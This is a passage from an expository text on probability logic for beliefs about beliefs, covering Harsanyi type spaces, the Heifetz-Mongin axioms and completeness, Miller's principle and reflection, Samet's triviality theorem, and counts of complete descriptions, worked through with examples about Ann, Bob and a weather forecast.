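The atom R is true in states 1 and 3. In states 1 and 2, Bob's measure assigns 0.8 to state 1 and 0.2 to state 2, so R has probability 0.8. In states 3 and 4, his measure assigns 0.2 to state 3 and 0.8 to state 4, so R has probability 0.2. L_Bob(0.7, R) is therefore true only in states 1 and 2. Ann's measure is the same in all four states and assigns 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 to states 1 and 2 together. Hence L_Ann(0.4, L_Bob(0.7, R)) is true in every state. It remains true in every state if 0.4 is replaced by 0.5, but is false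 in every state if 0.4 is replaced by 0.6.

In this type space L_Bob(0.7, R) is true in the same states as W, but this depends on Bob's having read the forecast. If his phone is dead, his measure in every state assigns 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 to the four states, so L_Bob(0.7, R) is true nowhere, while W is still true in states 1 and 2. P_Ann(W) ≥ 0.4 therefore does not by itself express Ann's belief about Bob.

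### When Ann is unsure whether Bob looked

Usually Ann would not know whether Bob had looked. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.6 and thinks that it has nothing to do with the weather or the forecast. Each of the four states then splits in two:

| State | Tomorrow | Forecast | Bob looked | Ann's probability for the state | Bob's probability for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | wet | yes | 0.24 | 0.8 |
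| 2 | dry | wet | yes | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 3 | rain | dry | yes | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 4 | dry | dry | yes | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 5 | rain | wet | no | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 6 | dry | wet | no | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 7 | rain | dry | no | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 8 | dry | dry | no | 0.16 | 0.5 |

L_Bob(0.7, R) is true only in states 1 and 2, so Ann assigns it probability 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3. The sentence L_Ann(0.4, L_Bob(0.7, R)) is now false.

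If Ann's probability that Bob looked is q, the answer is q/2. Her probabilities for rain and forecast do not depend on q, since states 1 and 5 together always have probability 0.4 and the totals for the other pairs are also fixed. Each q between 0 and 1 therefore gives a different situation, but the propositional probability calculus with atoms R and W cannot distinguish any of them.

Ann can now treat Bob's probability for rain like any other unknown number. She gives probability 0.3 to its being 0.8, 0.4 to its being 0.5 and 0.3 to its being 0.2. She can also update on information about it by ordinary conditioning. If she learns that Bob gives rain a probability of at least 0.7, only states 1 and 2 remain, and her own probability for rain rises from 0.5 to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. If she learns that he gives it exactly 0.5, states 5 to 8 remain, and her probability stays at 0.5.

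### Harsanyi's types

The economist John Harsanyi introduced this way of treating another agent's beliefs in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which studied games whose players don't know one another's payoffs. Player 1's choice depends on what she expects player 2's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi calls her first-order expectation. It also depends on what she thinks player 2 expects her own payoffs to be, which is her second-order expectation, and so on without end. For a Bayesian, the first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoffs, the second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and each further level is harder to work with. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

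Harsanyi described each player by a list of attributes. The list covers what the player knows about everyone's payoffs and whatever the others do not know about that player's probability distribution. One probability distribution over all the players' lists then includes beliefs about beliefs, because a belief is one of the entries that a player may be uncertain about.

Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms. Four chance events occur before the firms set their prices. Two of them determine the firms' costs and financial resources, one for each firm, and the other two determine how much each firm finds out about its rival. Each firm observes only its own pair of events, but both know the joint distribution of all four. Firm 1's beliefs about firm 2, including its beliefs about how much firm 2 knows, are the conditional probabilities given the pair that firm 1 observed.

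The table with eight states has the same structure. The forecast is one chance event, and whether Bob looks at it is another, which determines how much he learns. Bob's beliefs are conditional probabilities computed from Ann's eight numbers. Harsanyi called each possible list of a player's attributes a type. Bob has three types, depending on whether he saw a wet forecast, a dry forecast, or no forecast. Ann has only one type.

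These examples share a feature that Harsanyi called consistency, which means that everyone's beliefs come from one distribution by conditioning. He assumed it for most of his analysis and relaxed it later. The definition of a type space does not require it, as an example from Pacuit and Sack illustrates. Two players are uncertain whether an outcome is a or b, and each player has two types:

| Type | What it gives positive probability |
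|---|---|
| Player 1, t₁ | a with t₂: 1 |
| Player 1, t₁′ | a with t₂′: 0.3; b with t₂′: 0.7 |
| Player 2, t₂ | b with t₁: 0.5; a with t₁′: 0.5 |
| Player 2, t₂′ | b with t₁′: 1 |

Type t₁ of player 1 is certain that the outcome is a. Type t₂ assigns probability 0.5 to facing t₁, and so assigns probability 0.5 to player 1 being certain of a. If it is facing t₁, t₂ expects the outcome to be b and player 1 to be wrong.

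No single distribution can produce all four rows by conditioning. Suppose one did, and gave t₁ a positive probability. All of that probability would fall on the combination of a, t₁ and t₂, but t₂ gives probability 0 to a with t₁. So t₁ has probability 0, and so does t₂, since t₂ gives t₁ probability 0.5. If t₁′ had a positive probability, 30% of it would fall on a with t₂′, but t₂′ gives probability 0 to a with t₁′. So t₁′ has probability 0, and so does t₂′, since t₂′ gives t₁′ probability 1. All four types would then have probability 0, which is impossible. We can still evaluate every sentence with belief operators in this type space, because the truth condition uses each type's measure separately.

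In Harsanyi's sense, probability theory can handle beliefs about other agents' beliefs, because an ordinary probability measure is enough if the states include the other agent's beliefs. A modeller must still choose those states, and Aumann asks how the players are supposed to know the resulting model. The truth condition for L_Ann(0.4, L_Bob(0.7, R)) uses Bob's measure in every state to which Ann gives any weight, as if she knew what his measure is in each state.

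Aumann answers by building the states out of sentences. Each state is a complete list of sentences that could all be true together, including everything that follows from them. Bob's probability for a sentence in that state is the largest threshold r for which "Bob gives this sentence probability at least r" is on the list, or the limit of such thresholds if there is no largest one. Aumann proves that these numbers form a probability measure. The players need no separate information about the model, since each state is a full description in a language they understand. Aumann warns that only some events in a given type space correspond to a sentence. He also admits that he did not find a satisfactory set of proof rules for the language, so he had to define "follows from" by what is true in all models.

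### Axioms for belief operators

Heifetz and Mongin supplied the proof rules. They started from a list that Aumann had included in an earlier draft of his notes and later dropped. The list has six principles besides the laws of the propositional calculus. The table omits the agent's name because each principle holds for every agent.

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Every sentence has probability at least 0. | L(0, φ) |
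| A tautology has probability at least r, for every r up to 1. | L(r, φ or not φ) |
| Lower bounds for two exclusive parts add up. | If L(r, φ and ψ) and L(s, φ and not ψ), then L(r + s, φ) |
| If both parts fall short of their bounds, the whole falls short of the sum. | If not L(r, φ and ψ) and not L(s, φ and not ψ), then not L(r + s, φ) |
| A sentence and its negation cannot have more than 1 between them. | If L(r, φ), then not L(s, not φ), whenever r + s is more than 1 |
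| Provably equivalent sentences have the same probability. | If φ and ψ are provably equivalent, so are L(r, φ) and L(r, ψ) |

In the third and fourth rows, r + s must be at most 1.

The fifth principle prevents Bob from giving 0.7 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. It replaces all 55 bans and also covers every other threshold, agent and subject, including other agents' beliefs. The principles also settle how C relates to D, the atom for "Bob gives rain at least 0.5", because they let us prove that L_Bob(0.7, R) implies L_Bob(0.5, R). We can also prove that an agent gives a sentence at least as much probability as any sentence that provably implies it. So if Ann gives probability 0.4 to Bob giving rain at least 0.7, she gives at least 0.4 to Bob giving it at least 0.5.

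But the list has a gap. If Bob gives "R and W" at most 1/3, and gives "R and not W" less than 1/3, then he must give R less than 2/3. This is elementary arithmetic, yet Heifetz and Mongin proved that it doesn't follow from the six principles. They did so with a deliberately defective measure. Take three states, one with rain and a wet forecast, one with rain and a dry forecast, and one with no rain, and give them the probabilities

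1/3 + ε, 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε,

where ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary fraction. The total is 1 + ε. Since every threshold is an ordinary fraction, an excess this small violates none of the six principles. "R and W" counts as at most 1/3, because "at most 1/3" abbreviates "its negation has at least 2/3", and the other two states add up to exactly 2/3. "R and not W" has less than 1/3. But R has exactly 2/3, so the arithmetic fails while all six principles hold.

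Heifetz and Mongin close the gap with a rule based on counting. If two lists of sentences contain the same number of true sentences in every state, the probabilities on each list must have the same total. For example, the list "R", "W" and the list "R and W", "R or W" each contain two true sentences when R and W are both true, one when exactly one of them is true, and none when neither is. So if Bob gives R at least 0.6, W at least 0.7 and "R or W" at most 0.9, he must give "R and W" at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.4.

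The general rule applies to any two lists φ₁, …, φₘ and ψ₁, …, ψₙ for which it is provable that equally many sentences on each are true. It allows us to infer

if L(a₁, φ₁) and … and L(aₘ, φₘ), and M(b₂, ψ₂) and … and M(bₙ, ψₙ), then L(a₁ + … + aₘ − b₂ − … − bₙ, ψ₁),

provided that the final threshold lies between 0 and 1. Comparing the one-sentence list "R" with the list "R and not W", "R and W" excludes the infinitesimal example. The rule also yields both of Aumann's addition principles, so Heifetz and Mongin drop those from their final system and add the principle that a probability which is not at least r is at most r.

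The rule resembles the solution to an older problem in Bayesian theory. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, asked when a ranking of events from less to more probable matches some probability measure. He proposed several conditions, including that a comparison between two events should not reverse when the same third event, overlapping neither, is added to both. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a ranking that met his conditions but matched no probability measure. They repaired the conditions by comparing two lists of events in which each outcome appears the same number of times.

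By Heifetz and Mongin's completeness theorem, a sentence has a proof in their system exactly when it is true in every state of every type space. Any general principle about one Bayesian agent's beliefs about another's therefore has a proof if the language can express it. Adding introspection axioms, which make each agent certain of its own degrees of belief, gives a complete system for the narrower class of Harsanyi type spaces.

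For any unprovable sentence, the proof constructs a finite type space where that sentence is false. It uses only sentences built from the atoms and agents in the original sentence, with no deeper nesting and with thresholds that are multiples of one small fraction. Up to equivalence, there are finitely many such sentences, and the largest consistent lists of them are the states of the type space. Each list contains upper and lower bounds on an agent's probabilities, and the construction needs a measure that satisfies them. If there were none, some combination of the bounds would be contradictory, which the counting rule excludes.

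The proof also shows that, for any one sentence, the added-atom reply needs only finitely many atoms and premises. But the axioms determine which premises to write, and they are statements about belief operators. The theorem does not extend to conclusions drawn from infinitely many premises at once.

The counting rule is unwieldy, and Heifetz and Mongin left open whether a simpler complete system exists. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (Zhou 2014) gives one that is simpler to state. It keeps Aumann's addition principles and adds the rule that if a sentence provably implies L(s, φ) for every s below r, then it implies L(r, φ). This rule excludes the infinitesimal measure, since 1/3 − ε is at least every fraction below 1/3 but is not at least 1/3. However, each use of the rule needs infinitely many premises, so a proof that uses it can't be written out in full.

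### Knowledge and weighted sums

According to Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, the earliest logic to combine probability with operators for what agents know came from computer science. In *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994), Fagin and Halpern took the weighted inequalities of the propositional probability calculus, labelled each with an agent, and allowed such inequalities inside P( ). They also added an operator K_i, meaning "agent i knows that".

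In each state of Fagin and Halpern's models, each agent has a set of states it considers possible and a probability measure on some set of states. K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true when φ is true in every state that i considers possible. Perry lists the axioms in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*. Under the knowledge axioms, whatever an agent knows is true, and agents know both what they know and what they don't know. The probability axioms are those of the propositional calculus with agents' names attached. Fagin and Halpern treat the links between knowledge and probability as optional conditions, each with its own axiom. Under one, agents give probability 1 to whatever they know. Under another, all agents have the same probabilities in each state, which suits a coin tossed in public but is wrong for Ann and Bob once Bob has read the forecast.

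Probability 1 cannot replace the knowledge operator K, because an agent can assign probability 1 to something false. If Ann is certain that Bob's phone is dead when it isn't, she does not know that it is dead. Zhou proved a stronger result, that no sentence built from belief operators alone is equivalent to "agent i knows p". This holds even in a logic where an agent's probabilities uniquely determine the interpretation of "knows".

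Pacuit and Sack explain an example from Fagin and Halpern's paper that uses both operators. Bob receives a bit, 0 or 1. Ann knows that he has a bit but not its value, and she has no probability for that value. Bob then tosses a fair coin where she cannot see the result. He takes one action if the coin matches the bit (heads for 1, tails for 0) and another if it does not. There are four possible sequences of events.

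If we put all four combinations of bit and coin into one probability space, in which only heads and tails have probabilities, then "the coin matches" has no probability. We can instead give Ann one probability space for each value of the bit. In each, the coin matches with probability 1/2, so K_Ann(P_Ann(match) = 1/2) is true. Ann knows the probability of a match without having any probability for the bit. A strict Bayesian would object that Ann should have a probability p that the bit is 1, but her probability of a match would still be p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2.

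Weighted sums also make conditional beliefs expressible inside other beliefs. "Ann is at least 90 per cent sure that Bob's probability for rain given a wet forecast is at least 0.8" becomes

P_Ann(P_Bob(W) > 0 and P_Bob(R and W) − 0.8 × P_Bob(W) ≥ 0) ≥ 0.9.

Heifetz and Mongin object that this demands a lot of the agents. A weighted sum of probabilities is an expected value, so agents have to judge expected values directly as well as the probabilities of sentences. However, the richer language has simpler proof rules, because ordinary rules for linear inequalities replace the counting rule.

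### Thresholds and "more likely than"

Demey and Sack showed that a language with probability thresholds but no weighted sums cannot express a comparison between the probabilities of rain and a wet forecast. Nesting the thresholds doesn't help, and we can prove this by swapping two probabilities.

Suppose someone proposes a sentence S, built from atoms, connectives and belief operators, that is supposed to express "Ann gives R a higher probability than W". Suppose first that all its thresholds are multiples of 0.1. Take three states and two measures for Ann:

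| State | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| rain, dry forecast | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| no rain, wet forecast | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| no rain, dry forecast | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The second measure swaps the first two numbers. In each of the two type spaces, Ann has the same measure in every state. She considers R more probable than W under the first measure and less probable under the second.

The swap moves no event's probability across a multiple of 0.1. The probability of the first state falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and that of the second rises from 0.32 to 0.34. The probability of the first and third states together falls from 0.68 to 0.66, and that of the second and third together rises from 0.66 to 0.68. All other events keep their probabilities.

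We can check, working from the inside of S outwards, that each part of S is true in the same states in both type spaces. This holds for the atoms, and if it holds for two sentences, it holds for their combinations with "not" and "and". If it holds for φ, the probability of φ is on the same side of r under both of Ann's measures, so it also holds for L_Ann(r, φ). If S mentions other agents, we can give each of them one measure and use it in both type spaces. S therefore has the same truth value in both, but Ann gives R more probability than W in only one, so S doesn't express the comparison.

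The argument works for any other finite set of thresholds. We add 1 minus each threshold to the set, then choose two different numbers below 1/2 that lie between the same two adjacent members of the enlarged set. These numbers are the probabilities of the first two states, and the third state gets the remainder.

Some comparisons can still be expressed. "Bob thinks rain is more likely than not" means that he gives rain a probability above 0.5, which is the negation of L_Bob(0.5, not R). Infinitely long sentences would let us express every comparison. R is more likely than W exactly when some fraction r is at most the probability of R and greater than the probability of W, so the sentence would have one clause for each fraction, joined by "or".

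Fagin and Halpern's language has a similar limit when the comparison is between agents. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár note that its grammar allows only one agent's label in each inequality, so P_Ann(R) − P_Bob(R) > 0 is not a sentence. No other sentence in the language expresses this comparison either. Take two states, rain and no rain, and let Ann and Bob both give rain the probability x in both states, where x is an irrational number. In any sentence, each inequality about one of them reduces to a comparison of x with a fraction, or to one that doesn't depend on x. Since x never equals the fraction, we can raise Ann's probability slightly without changing the truth value of any inequality in the sentence. Ann is then more confident of rain than Bob, but the sentence has the same truth value as before. To express "Ann is more confident than Bob", the language must allow both agents' labels in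 one inequality.

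## When a belief about a belief says something new

We can nest belief operators to any depth, but another layer does not always add information. For example, if "Ann gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" and "Ann is certain that she gives rain a probability of at least 0.7" are true in exactly the same states, the outer operator in the second sentence adds nothing and we can delete it. Whether they are depends on how well Ann knows her own beliefs, so we start with a single agent who has beliefs about her own beliefs.

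Kyburg (1987) argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that we can always replace probabilities of probabilities with marginals of a joint distribution. A joint distribution gives probabilities to combinations of values of several quantities, and the marginal for one quantity is found by summing over the others. The eight-state table for Ann and Bob is a joint distribution, and Ann's probability of 0.3 that Bob gives rain a probability of 0.8 comes from its marginal for Bob's probability. But Kyburg's argument is about the probability measure, and a language still needs a sentence for the event that Bob gives rain 0.8.

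### Miller's principle and the paradox

In 1966 the philosopher David Miller discussed a principle that connects two probability functions, P and Q. In its usual modern form it is

P(E given that Q(E) = p) = p,

for every event E and every number p for which the condition has positive probability. In words, on the supposition that Q gives E the probability p, P gives it p as well. Several philosophers later defended versions of the principle. Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, compares them and finds that they differ mainly in what P and Q are:

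| Version | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| David Lewis (1980), the "Principal Principle" | a person's degrees of belief | objective probabilities |
| Bas van Fraassen (1984), "Reflection" | a person's degrees of belief now | the same person's degrees of belief later |
| Haim Gaifman (1988) | an agent's degrees of belief | an expert's |
| Brian Skyrms (1980) | a person's degrees of belief | the same degrees of belief |

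The eight-state table satisfies the principle with Ann's measure as P and Bob's as Q, so Ann treats Bob as an expert on rain. We have already seen her adopt his probability when he gives rain 0.8 or 0.5. Given that he gives it 0.2, her probability of rain is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2.

Miller himself thought the principle contradicted the rules of probability. He substituted Q(not E) for p, so that the condition became Q(E) = Q(not E). This holds exactly when Q(E) is 1/2, so the conditional probability must be 1/2. But according to the new formula it is Q(not E), so Q(not E) must be 1/2 whatever E is, which is absurd. Karl Popper praised this as an "important and indeed brilliant discovery" and concluded that no inductive logic could have the form of the probability calculus. J. L. Mackie answered in *Miller's so-called paradox of information* (1966), Miller replied with a note on the "so-called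 so-called paradox", and Colin Howson and Graham Oddie returned to the subject in 1979.

Samet remarks that the paradox seems to vanish once we state the principle in a rigorous model, and the eight-state table shows why. Let E be rain and Q Bob's measure. His probability for no rain is 0.2 in states 1 and 2, 0.8 in states 3 and 4, and 0.5 in states 5 to 8. Q(not E) therefore varies from state to state, but the principle covers only fixed numbers. Q(E) = Q(not E) only in states 5 to 8. Given those states, Ann's probability for rain is 0.5, which equals Bob's probability for no rain there. Miller's conclusion extends this equality to states 1 to 4, where it is false.

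Such a model was missing in 1966 because one can condition only on an event, and an ordinary probability space has no events about anyone's probabilities. Harsanyi's type spaces soon supplied them. Gaifman, who had not seen Harsanyi's work, found the same solution while studying Miller's principle. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 1986, reprinted 2016) motivates the subject by calling knowledge of probabilities the basic kind of knowledge that experimental science now provides. According to *Conditional belief types* (Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet 2014), Gaifman starts from an operator that takes an event E and an interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and returns the event that the probability of E lies in that interval. The axioms on this operator characterize the models in which each state has its own probability measure.

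### Reflection on future beliefs

Van Fraassen's version concerns one person's beliefs at two times. Samet illustrates it with a question to John. Given that next month you will think it at least 0.3 probable that Clinton completes a full term, and at least 0.8 probable that Saddam Hussein still rules in 2010, do you now agree with those bounds? Samet expects John to say yes, because supposing this already puts him in the position he will be in next month.

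The answer matters for the definition of a Bayesian agent. She is usually defined as someone who becomes certain of some fact and conditions her earlier beliefs on it. Critics object that people often change their minds without being able to name such a fact. For example, a short conversation may change our opinion of someone's honesty without teaching us anything definite. Samet defines a Bayesian agent without mentioning learning, as one who answers yes to every question like John's. He proves from this definition that she is certain of her later beliefs, and that they are her earlier beliefs conditioned on the event that she holds those later beliefs. Both results hold except perhaps in a set of states with prior probability 0. Samet notes that Gaifman had already obtained very similar results.

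John's question mentions two events, and Samet notes that asking about one at a time is not enough. The following example shows why. Ann's prior gives three states a probability of 1/3 each, and tomorrow her beliefs will depend on the state:

| State | Ann's beliefs tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 for state 1, 1/2 for state 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 for state 2, 1/2 for state 3 |
| 3 | 1/2 for state 3, 1/2 for state 1 |

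Suppose that tomorrow she will give state 1 a probability of 1/2. This happens only in states 1 and 3, and conditional on those states her prior also gives state 1 a probability of 1/2, as the principle requires. The principle also holds for every other single event. Yet she will not be certain of her own beliefs, since in state 1 she gives probability 1/2 to state 2, where her beliefs are different. The failure appears when we consider two events together. She will give states 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each only in state 1, so conditional on her doing so, her prior gives state 1 a probability of 1, not 1/2.

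### Averaging one's present beliefs

In Skyrms's version, P and Q are the same measure, so Ann conditions on her own current degree of belief in rain. If she always knows what that degree is, conditioning on it changes nothing, because she already gives its true value probability 1. Skyrms and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that people may be unsure of their own degrees of belief, and that the principle then places a sensible limit on how unsure they can be.

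Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, works out how much room this leaves. He uses finite type spaces for one agent and states three axioms:

- Triviality: if Ann gives f probability p, she gives probability 1 to the claim that she gives f probability p.
- Averaging: if Ann gives probability q₁ to the claim that she gives f probability p₁, q₂ to the claim that she gives it p₂, and so on, and the q's add up to 1, then she gives f probability q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + ….
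- Reflection: Ann's probability for f, given that she gives f probability p, is p.

Triviality is the introspection condition that an agent is certain of her own probabilities. Samet chose the name because the condition makes higher-order beliefs trivial to work out from first-order ones. For beliefs without numbers, logicians need two introspection axioms, one for what the agent believes and one for what she does not, but for probabilities one axiom is enough. If Ann does not give rain 0.7, she gives it some other probability, say 0.5. By triviality she is certain that she gives it 0.5, and therefore certain that she does not give it 0.7.

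Averaging follows from triviality, because an introspective Ann gives all the weight to one p, the true one. Samet proves that averaging is not much weaker than triviality, since anyone whose beliefs satisfy averaging is certain that her beliefs satisfy triviality. It may seem much weaker because Ann could apparently satisfy it while torn between "I give rain 0.8" and "I give rain 0.2", as long as her actual probability was the weighted average of the two.

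The proof treats the type space as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from state to state, with chances that depend only on the current state. Let Pₛ be Ann's measure in state s, and let Pₛ(t) also be the chance of jumping from s to t. Averaging then becomes

Pₛ(F) = the sum over all states t of Pₛ(t) × Pₜ(F),

for every state s and event F. The right-hand side is the chance of being in F after two jumps from s, and the left-hand side is the chance after one. A distribution that another jump leaves unchanged is called stationary, so averaging requires Ann's measure in every state to be stationary.

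The rest follows from standard facts about finite chains. The states divide into closed groups, which the chain never leaves once it enters, and leftover states, which it eventually leaves for good. Each closed group has exactly one stationary distribution, and every stationary distribution gives the leftover states probability zero.

1. In a state of a closed group, Ann's measure gives the whole group probability 1 and is stationary. There is only one such distribution, so she has the same measure throughout the group.
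2. She is therefore certain that she has the measure she does have, and triviality holds in every state of the group.
3. In a leftover state her measure is stationary too, so it gives probability 1 to the closed groups.
4. In every state, then, Ann gives probability 1 to states where triviality holds.

Triviality itself can still fail in the leftover states, as in this small example:

| State | Weather | Ann's beliefs | Her probability for rain |
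|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | certain of state 1 | 1 |
| 2 | dry | certain of state 2 | 0 |
| 3 | rain | 1/2 for state 1, 1/2 for state 2 | 0.5 |

In state 3 Ann gives rain probability 0.5. She also gives probability 0.5 to being certain of rain and 0.5 to being certain of no rain. The average of 1 and 0 with these weights is 0.5, matching her probability of rain, as it should. But she gives probability 0 to being undecided, even though she is undecided.

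The same thing happens whenever averaging holds and triviality fails. In such a state, Ann divides her belief between at least two closed groups. Suppose she gives one of them probability 0.3. In every state she considers possible, she gives that group probability 1 or 0, so she is certain that she does not give it 0.3.

Skyrms showed that reflection implies averaging. The claims "I give f probability p₁", "I give f probability p₂" and so on exclude one another and together have probability 1. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be Ann's probabilities for these claims. By reflection, her probability that f and the first claim are both true is q₁p₁, her probability that f and the second are both true is q₂p₂, and so on. These products add up to her probability for f. Samet proves the converse, so under reflection Ann must also be certain that she is introspective.

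### Agents who are unsure of their own beliefs

Skyrms and Jeffrey kept averaging and gave up triviality because they wanted to describe someone who wonders how confident she is. Their approach lost most of its appeal with Samet's theorem, which shows that averaging permits only someone who is certain that she knows exactly how confident she is, though she may be wrong about that.

If we also give up averaging, an agent can be really uncertain about her own probabilities. In a two-state model from Samet, it rains in state 1 but not in state 2. Ann gives the two states probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 in state 1, and 2/3 and 1/3 in state 2. So in state 1 she gives rain 1/3, but thinks it 2/3 probable that she gives it 2/3. The average is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, not her actual 1/3. Ann still breaks no law of probability, since each of her measures is an ordinary one and every axiom of Heifetz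 and Mongin's basic system holds in the model.

Whether real people are introspective in this way depends on what a degree of belief is. If it is a disposition to bet, Ann may have to discover hers by watching herself bet, and she can get it wrong. But Samet reports that some logicians consider it part of the meaning of "believe" that whoever believes something also believes that she believes it. He adds that if Ann is not introspective, she gives positive probability to false claims about her own beliefs. This is strange, but those who doubt introspection can reply that people are often mistaken about themselves. Game theorists usually assume introspection, and we can treat it as part of the ideal of a perfectly self-aware agent, but neither the language nor its models depend on it.

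When Ann is uncertain of her own probabilities, a statement of what she believes about her own belief can add information. In the two-state model, if state 1 is the true one, "Ann gives at least 0.6 to her giving rain at least 0.6" is true, because she gives a probability of 2/3 to state 2, where she gives rain at least 0.6. But "Ann gives rain at least 0.6" is false, because in state 1 she gives rain less than that.

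### Which nested sentences collapse

For an introspective agent, Zhou proves that many nested sentences are equivalent to sentences without nesting. Suppose that Ann is the only agent, so that the belief operator L(r, φ) needs no name. Let φ be any sentence, and let ψ be a sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" entirely from statements of the form L(s, …). A sentence like ψ describes only Ann's beliefs, so it may not contain a bare atom outside a belief operator. For every r above 0, three equivalences hold:

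| Nested sentence | Equivalent sentence |
|---|---|
| L(r, ψ) | ψ |
| L(r, φ and ψ) | L(r, φ) and ψ |
| L(r, φ or ψ) | L(r, φ) or ψ |

All three hold because Ann is certain of ψ if it is true and certain that it is false if it is false. She therefore gives "φ and ψ" the same probability as φ if ψ is true, and a probability of 0 if ψ is false. By the first row, "I give at least 0.6 to my giving rain at least 0.8" is true exactly when "I give rain at least 0.8" is. The outer threshold, here 0.6, can be any number above 0. It can't be 0 because everything has a probability of at least 0, so L(0, ψ) is true even when ψ is false.

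Zhou calls a sentence normal if we can build it up by steps that these equivalences cover, and concludes that every normal sentence is equivalent to one of depth 1 or less. Some sentences are not normal. Suppose Ann says she is at least 60 per cent sure that it will rain if and only if she gives a wet forecast a probability of at least 0.5. The content of her outer belief is "(R and L(0.5, W)) or (not R and not L(0.5, W))". This mixes a fact about the weather with a fact about Ann's beliefs, and none of the three rows fits. We also cannot split the outer belief into separate beliefs about the parts, since bounds on the probabilities of two sentences do not fix the probability of their conjunction. Zhou's equivalences therefore do not show whether such sentences reduce to depth 1 or less.

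They collapse as well, though, if we split into cases. Either Ann gives a wet forecast at least 0.5 or she doesn't, and she is certain which. If she does, the sentence inside reduces to R. If she doesn't, it reduces to "not R". The whole is therefore equivalent to

(L(0.5, W) and L(0.6, R)) or (not L(0.5, W) and L(0.6, not R)),

which has depth 1. The method works for any sentence. We list the belief statements that occur just inside an operator, take each combination of truth values for them as a case, and use the second equivalence in each case. Starting with the innermost operators and working outwards removes all nesting. An introspective agent on her own therefore gains no expressive power from nested beliefs.

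With several agents, the equivalences still let us delete the outer of two operators when the inner one directly follows it and belongs to the same agent. "Ann is at least 90 per cent sure that she is at least 40 per cent sure that Bob is at least 70 per cent sure of rain" reduces to "Ann is at least 40 per cent sure that Bob is at least 70 per cent sure of rain". We cannot reduce it further, because Ann is certain of her own beliefs but not of Bob's.

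### Counting complete descriptions

We can see how much two agents' beliefs add by counting complete descriptions. If we restrict the language to finitely many atoms and thresholds, a complete description is a consistent list of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the restricted language, either that sentence or its negation.

For one introspective agent, there are finitely many complete descriptions of the facts and the agent's beliefs. With a single atom R for rain and the thresholds 0, 1/2 and 1, Ann's probability for rain can be exactly 0, between 0 and 1/2, exactly 1/2, between 1/2 and 1, or exactly 1. Zhou proves that the facts and the agent's beliefs are independent, so each of these five cases can occur with or without rain, which gives ten descriptions. Sentences of depth 2 or more add none, because a description that is complete for depth 1 has only one consistent extension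 to each greater depth. With thresholds in steps of 1/q, one atom yields 2(2q + 1) descriptions, or 42 if the steps are tenths.

For two agents, with the same atom and the same three thresholds, there are as many complete descriptions as there are real numbers. Zhou adapts the proof from a construction for knowledge without probabilities. Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces*, start with an obvious idea and show that it fails. Take a fact, let one agent know it or not know it, let the other agent know or not know that, and keep alternating. There are two choices at each step, so the infinite lists are as numerous as the real numbers. But some of the lists are contradictory. In their example, Adam and Eve are waiting for a telephone call from Godot:

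1. Godot has called.
2. Adam knows 1.
3. Eve does not know 2.
4. Adam does not know 3.
5. Eve knows 4.

The first four statements can all be true, for example if Adam took the call alone and left Eve a message, she has not played it, and he does not know whether she has. Suppose someone then tells Eve statement 4. She can reason that if Adam had missed the call, he would know that she could not know he had taken it, so he would know statement 3. Since he doesn't know statement 3, he must have taken the call. So Eve knows statement 2, which contradicts statement 3. Hart and colleagues did not know whether the lists without such contradictions are as numerous as the real numbers.

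They avoid the difficulty by using "knows whether" instead of "knows that". Ann knows whether it will rain if she knows that it will or knows that it won't. The phrase describes her state of mind and reveals nothing about the weather, so a chain of such statements can't carry information back in the way that misled the first attempt. A state in their model is a pair of infinite sequences of the digits 0 and 1, a₀a₁a₂… and b₀b₁b₂…, with the same first digit. The digits have these meanings:

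| Digit | It is 1 exactly when |
|---|---|
| a₀ and b₀ | it will rain |
| a₁ | Ann knows whether it will rain |
| b₁ | Bob knows whether it will rain |
| a₂ | Ann knows whether Bob knows whether it will rain |
| b₂ | Bob knows whether Ann knows whether it will rain |

Hart and colleagues give the digits these meanings by specifying what each agent can observe. Ann sees all the a-digits after the first. Wherever one of them is 1, she also sees the b-digit one place earlier. If a₂ is 1, for instance, she sees b₁ and so knows whether Bob knows whether it will rain. Otherwise she cannot tell. Bob's information follows the same rule with the letters exchanged. The digits after the first can take any combination of values, so every list of "knows whether" statements and their negations is true in some state.

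Zhou replaces knowledge with high probability. Ann strongly believes whether it will rain, at level r, if she assigns probability at least r to rain or to no rain. In each state, her measure gives total probability 1 to the states that fit what she sees and treats every digit she does not see as a fair coin toss. If a₂ is 1, she is certain of b₁ and so strongly believes whether it is 1. If a₂ is 0, she gives b₁ = 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, which is less than r, so she does not.

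The level r must therefore be above 1/2. At 1/2 or below, everyone would strongly believe whether any given event holds, because the probabilities of the event and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The negated statements would then never be true, and most of the lists would be contradictory. At any level above 1/2, every list can be true. Zhou extends the count to any finite number of atoms and any finite number of agents greater than one. There can't be more descriptions than real numbers, because the restricted language has only countably many sentences.

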